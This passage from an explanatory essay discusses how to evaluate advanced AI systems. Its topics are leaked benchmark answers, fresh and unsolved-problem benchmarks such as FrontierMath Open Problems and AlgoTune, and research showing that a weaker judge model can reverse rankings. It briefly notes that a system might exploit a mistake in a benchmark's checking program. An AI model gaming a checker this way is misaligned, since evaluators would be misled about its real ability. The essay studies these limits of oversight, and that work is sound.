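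New questions avoid this, because the evaluator can publish them after the test. The CRUX study of AI research similarly used unpublished papers. One has since become public, and a future model may have been trained on it, so the next test will need another paper and another group of willing authors. New questions may also be harder or easier than the old ones, as researchers found when they rebuilt the ImageNet test. An evaluator can adjust for this by testing some older systems on both sets.

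Writing new questions takes time and money. In a podcast by Epoch AI, one speaker mentions benchmarks that cost millions of dollars. Another describes his work on MirrorCode, a benchmark in which an AI system has to rewrite a program without seeing its source code. AI systems mastered many of the early tasks before it was ready for release. The speakers suggest testing or publishing a few hard tasks before spending months on the rest.

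### Problems that nobody has solved

An evaluator can avoid leaked answers altogether by asking questions whose answers nobody knows, as long as a solution is easy to check. Until 2019, for example, nobody knew three whole numbers whose cubes add up to 42. The mathematicians Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found them with a huge computer search. Each number has 17 digits, but a computer can check the sum instantly.

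Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* consists of mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve. Each contributor also writes a program that checks proposed solutions, so the test needs no answer key and can go beyond what human experts can do. Suitable problems are hard to find because they must be unsolved, reasonably interesting, and checkable by a program. Most mathematical questions ask for a proof rather than an object that a program can test. Formal languages such as Lean let a computer check a proof step by step, but somebody still has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended.

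A solution is strong evidence of ability, but a failure is hard to interpret, because the problem may be only slightly too hard for the system or may have no solution. A solution also does not show how the system found it. Epoch AI chooses problems that seem likely to need new ideas, but a system might solve one by an enormous search instead. The checking program can also contain a mistake that a system exploits, so people should examine any surprising solution.

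Optimisation problems work similarly but don't require a complete solution. The AlgoTune benchmark, for example, measures how much AI systems can speed up numerical programs. An evaluator can check that one program is faster than another and gives the same results without knowing the fastest possible program. Scores can keep rising after AI systems pass the best human programmers, but code that nobody can maintain loses no points on a measure of speed.

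### When the work is beyond its judges

People can often recognise good work that they could not have produced. For example, a mathematician can follow a proof she would never have found. People have more trouble judging a system when it is right about things they get wrong.

Dorner and colleagues show that a judge weaker than the systems it evaluates can completely reverse their ranking. Suppose each question on a test has two possible answers, and the judge marks systems by comparing their answers with its own, which are right for 70% of the questions. A system that gets those questions right, plus another 10% of the test, agrees with the judge on the 70% that both get right and the 20% that both get wrong, so it scores 90%. A perfect system agrees with the judge only on the 70%, so it scores 70%. The example assumes that better systems never miss a question the judge gets right. Real systems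 do not fit this assumption perfectly, but when the researchers used an older model's answers to mark ten leading models, the order changed a great deal.

Checking a sample of a judge's verdicts against correct answers can fix the judge's bias, but the judge then saves little work. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge is no more accurate than the system it marks, it can't reduce the number of correct answers needed by more than half, however many verdicts it gives. Larger savings were rare in their experiments and occurred only when a leading model judged much weaker ones. There may be no stronger judge for the strongest new system. When experts can't tell which answers are correct, their verdicts can't fix the bias either.

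What evaluators can still do depends on the work:

| Kind of work | What people can still check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs and mathematical constructions | Whether a program accepts them | Whether the result matters |
| Faster programs and better designs | Measured performance against the best known | Effects that nobody measured |
| Games, forecasts and medical treatments | What happens, over many cases | Rare or very late effects |
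| Research papers, legal strategy and policy advice | Facts, calculations and sources | Whether the whole is better than an expert's own work |

Evaluators can judge chess programs by outcomes, although the programs have been stronger than any human player for years and even grandmasters can't always explain their moves. Anyone who knows the rules can count the wins. Forecasts also produce a clear result, though an evaluator needs many of them to tell skill from luck. Outcomes are harder to measure for a new medical treatment, which needs a trial that may take years and still miss a rare side effect.

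For the last kind of work in the table, experts can find mistakes in the parts but may not be able to judge the whole. A pension expert comparing two reform plans written by AI systems can check the arithmetic and ask other experts which plan they prefer. If both plans rely on reasoning that none of the experts can follow, their preference is weak evidence of which plan is better. The government can adopt only one plan, so even after thirty years nobody will know how the other would have turned out.
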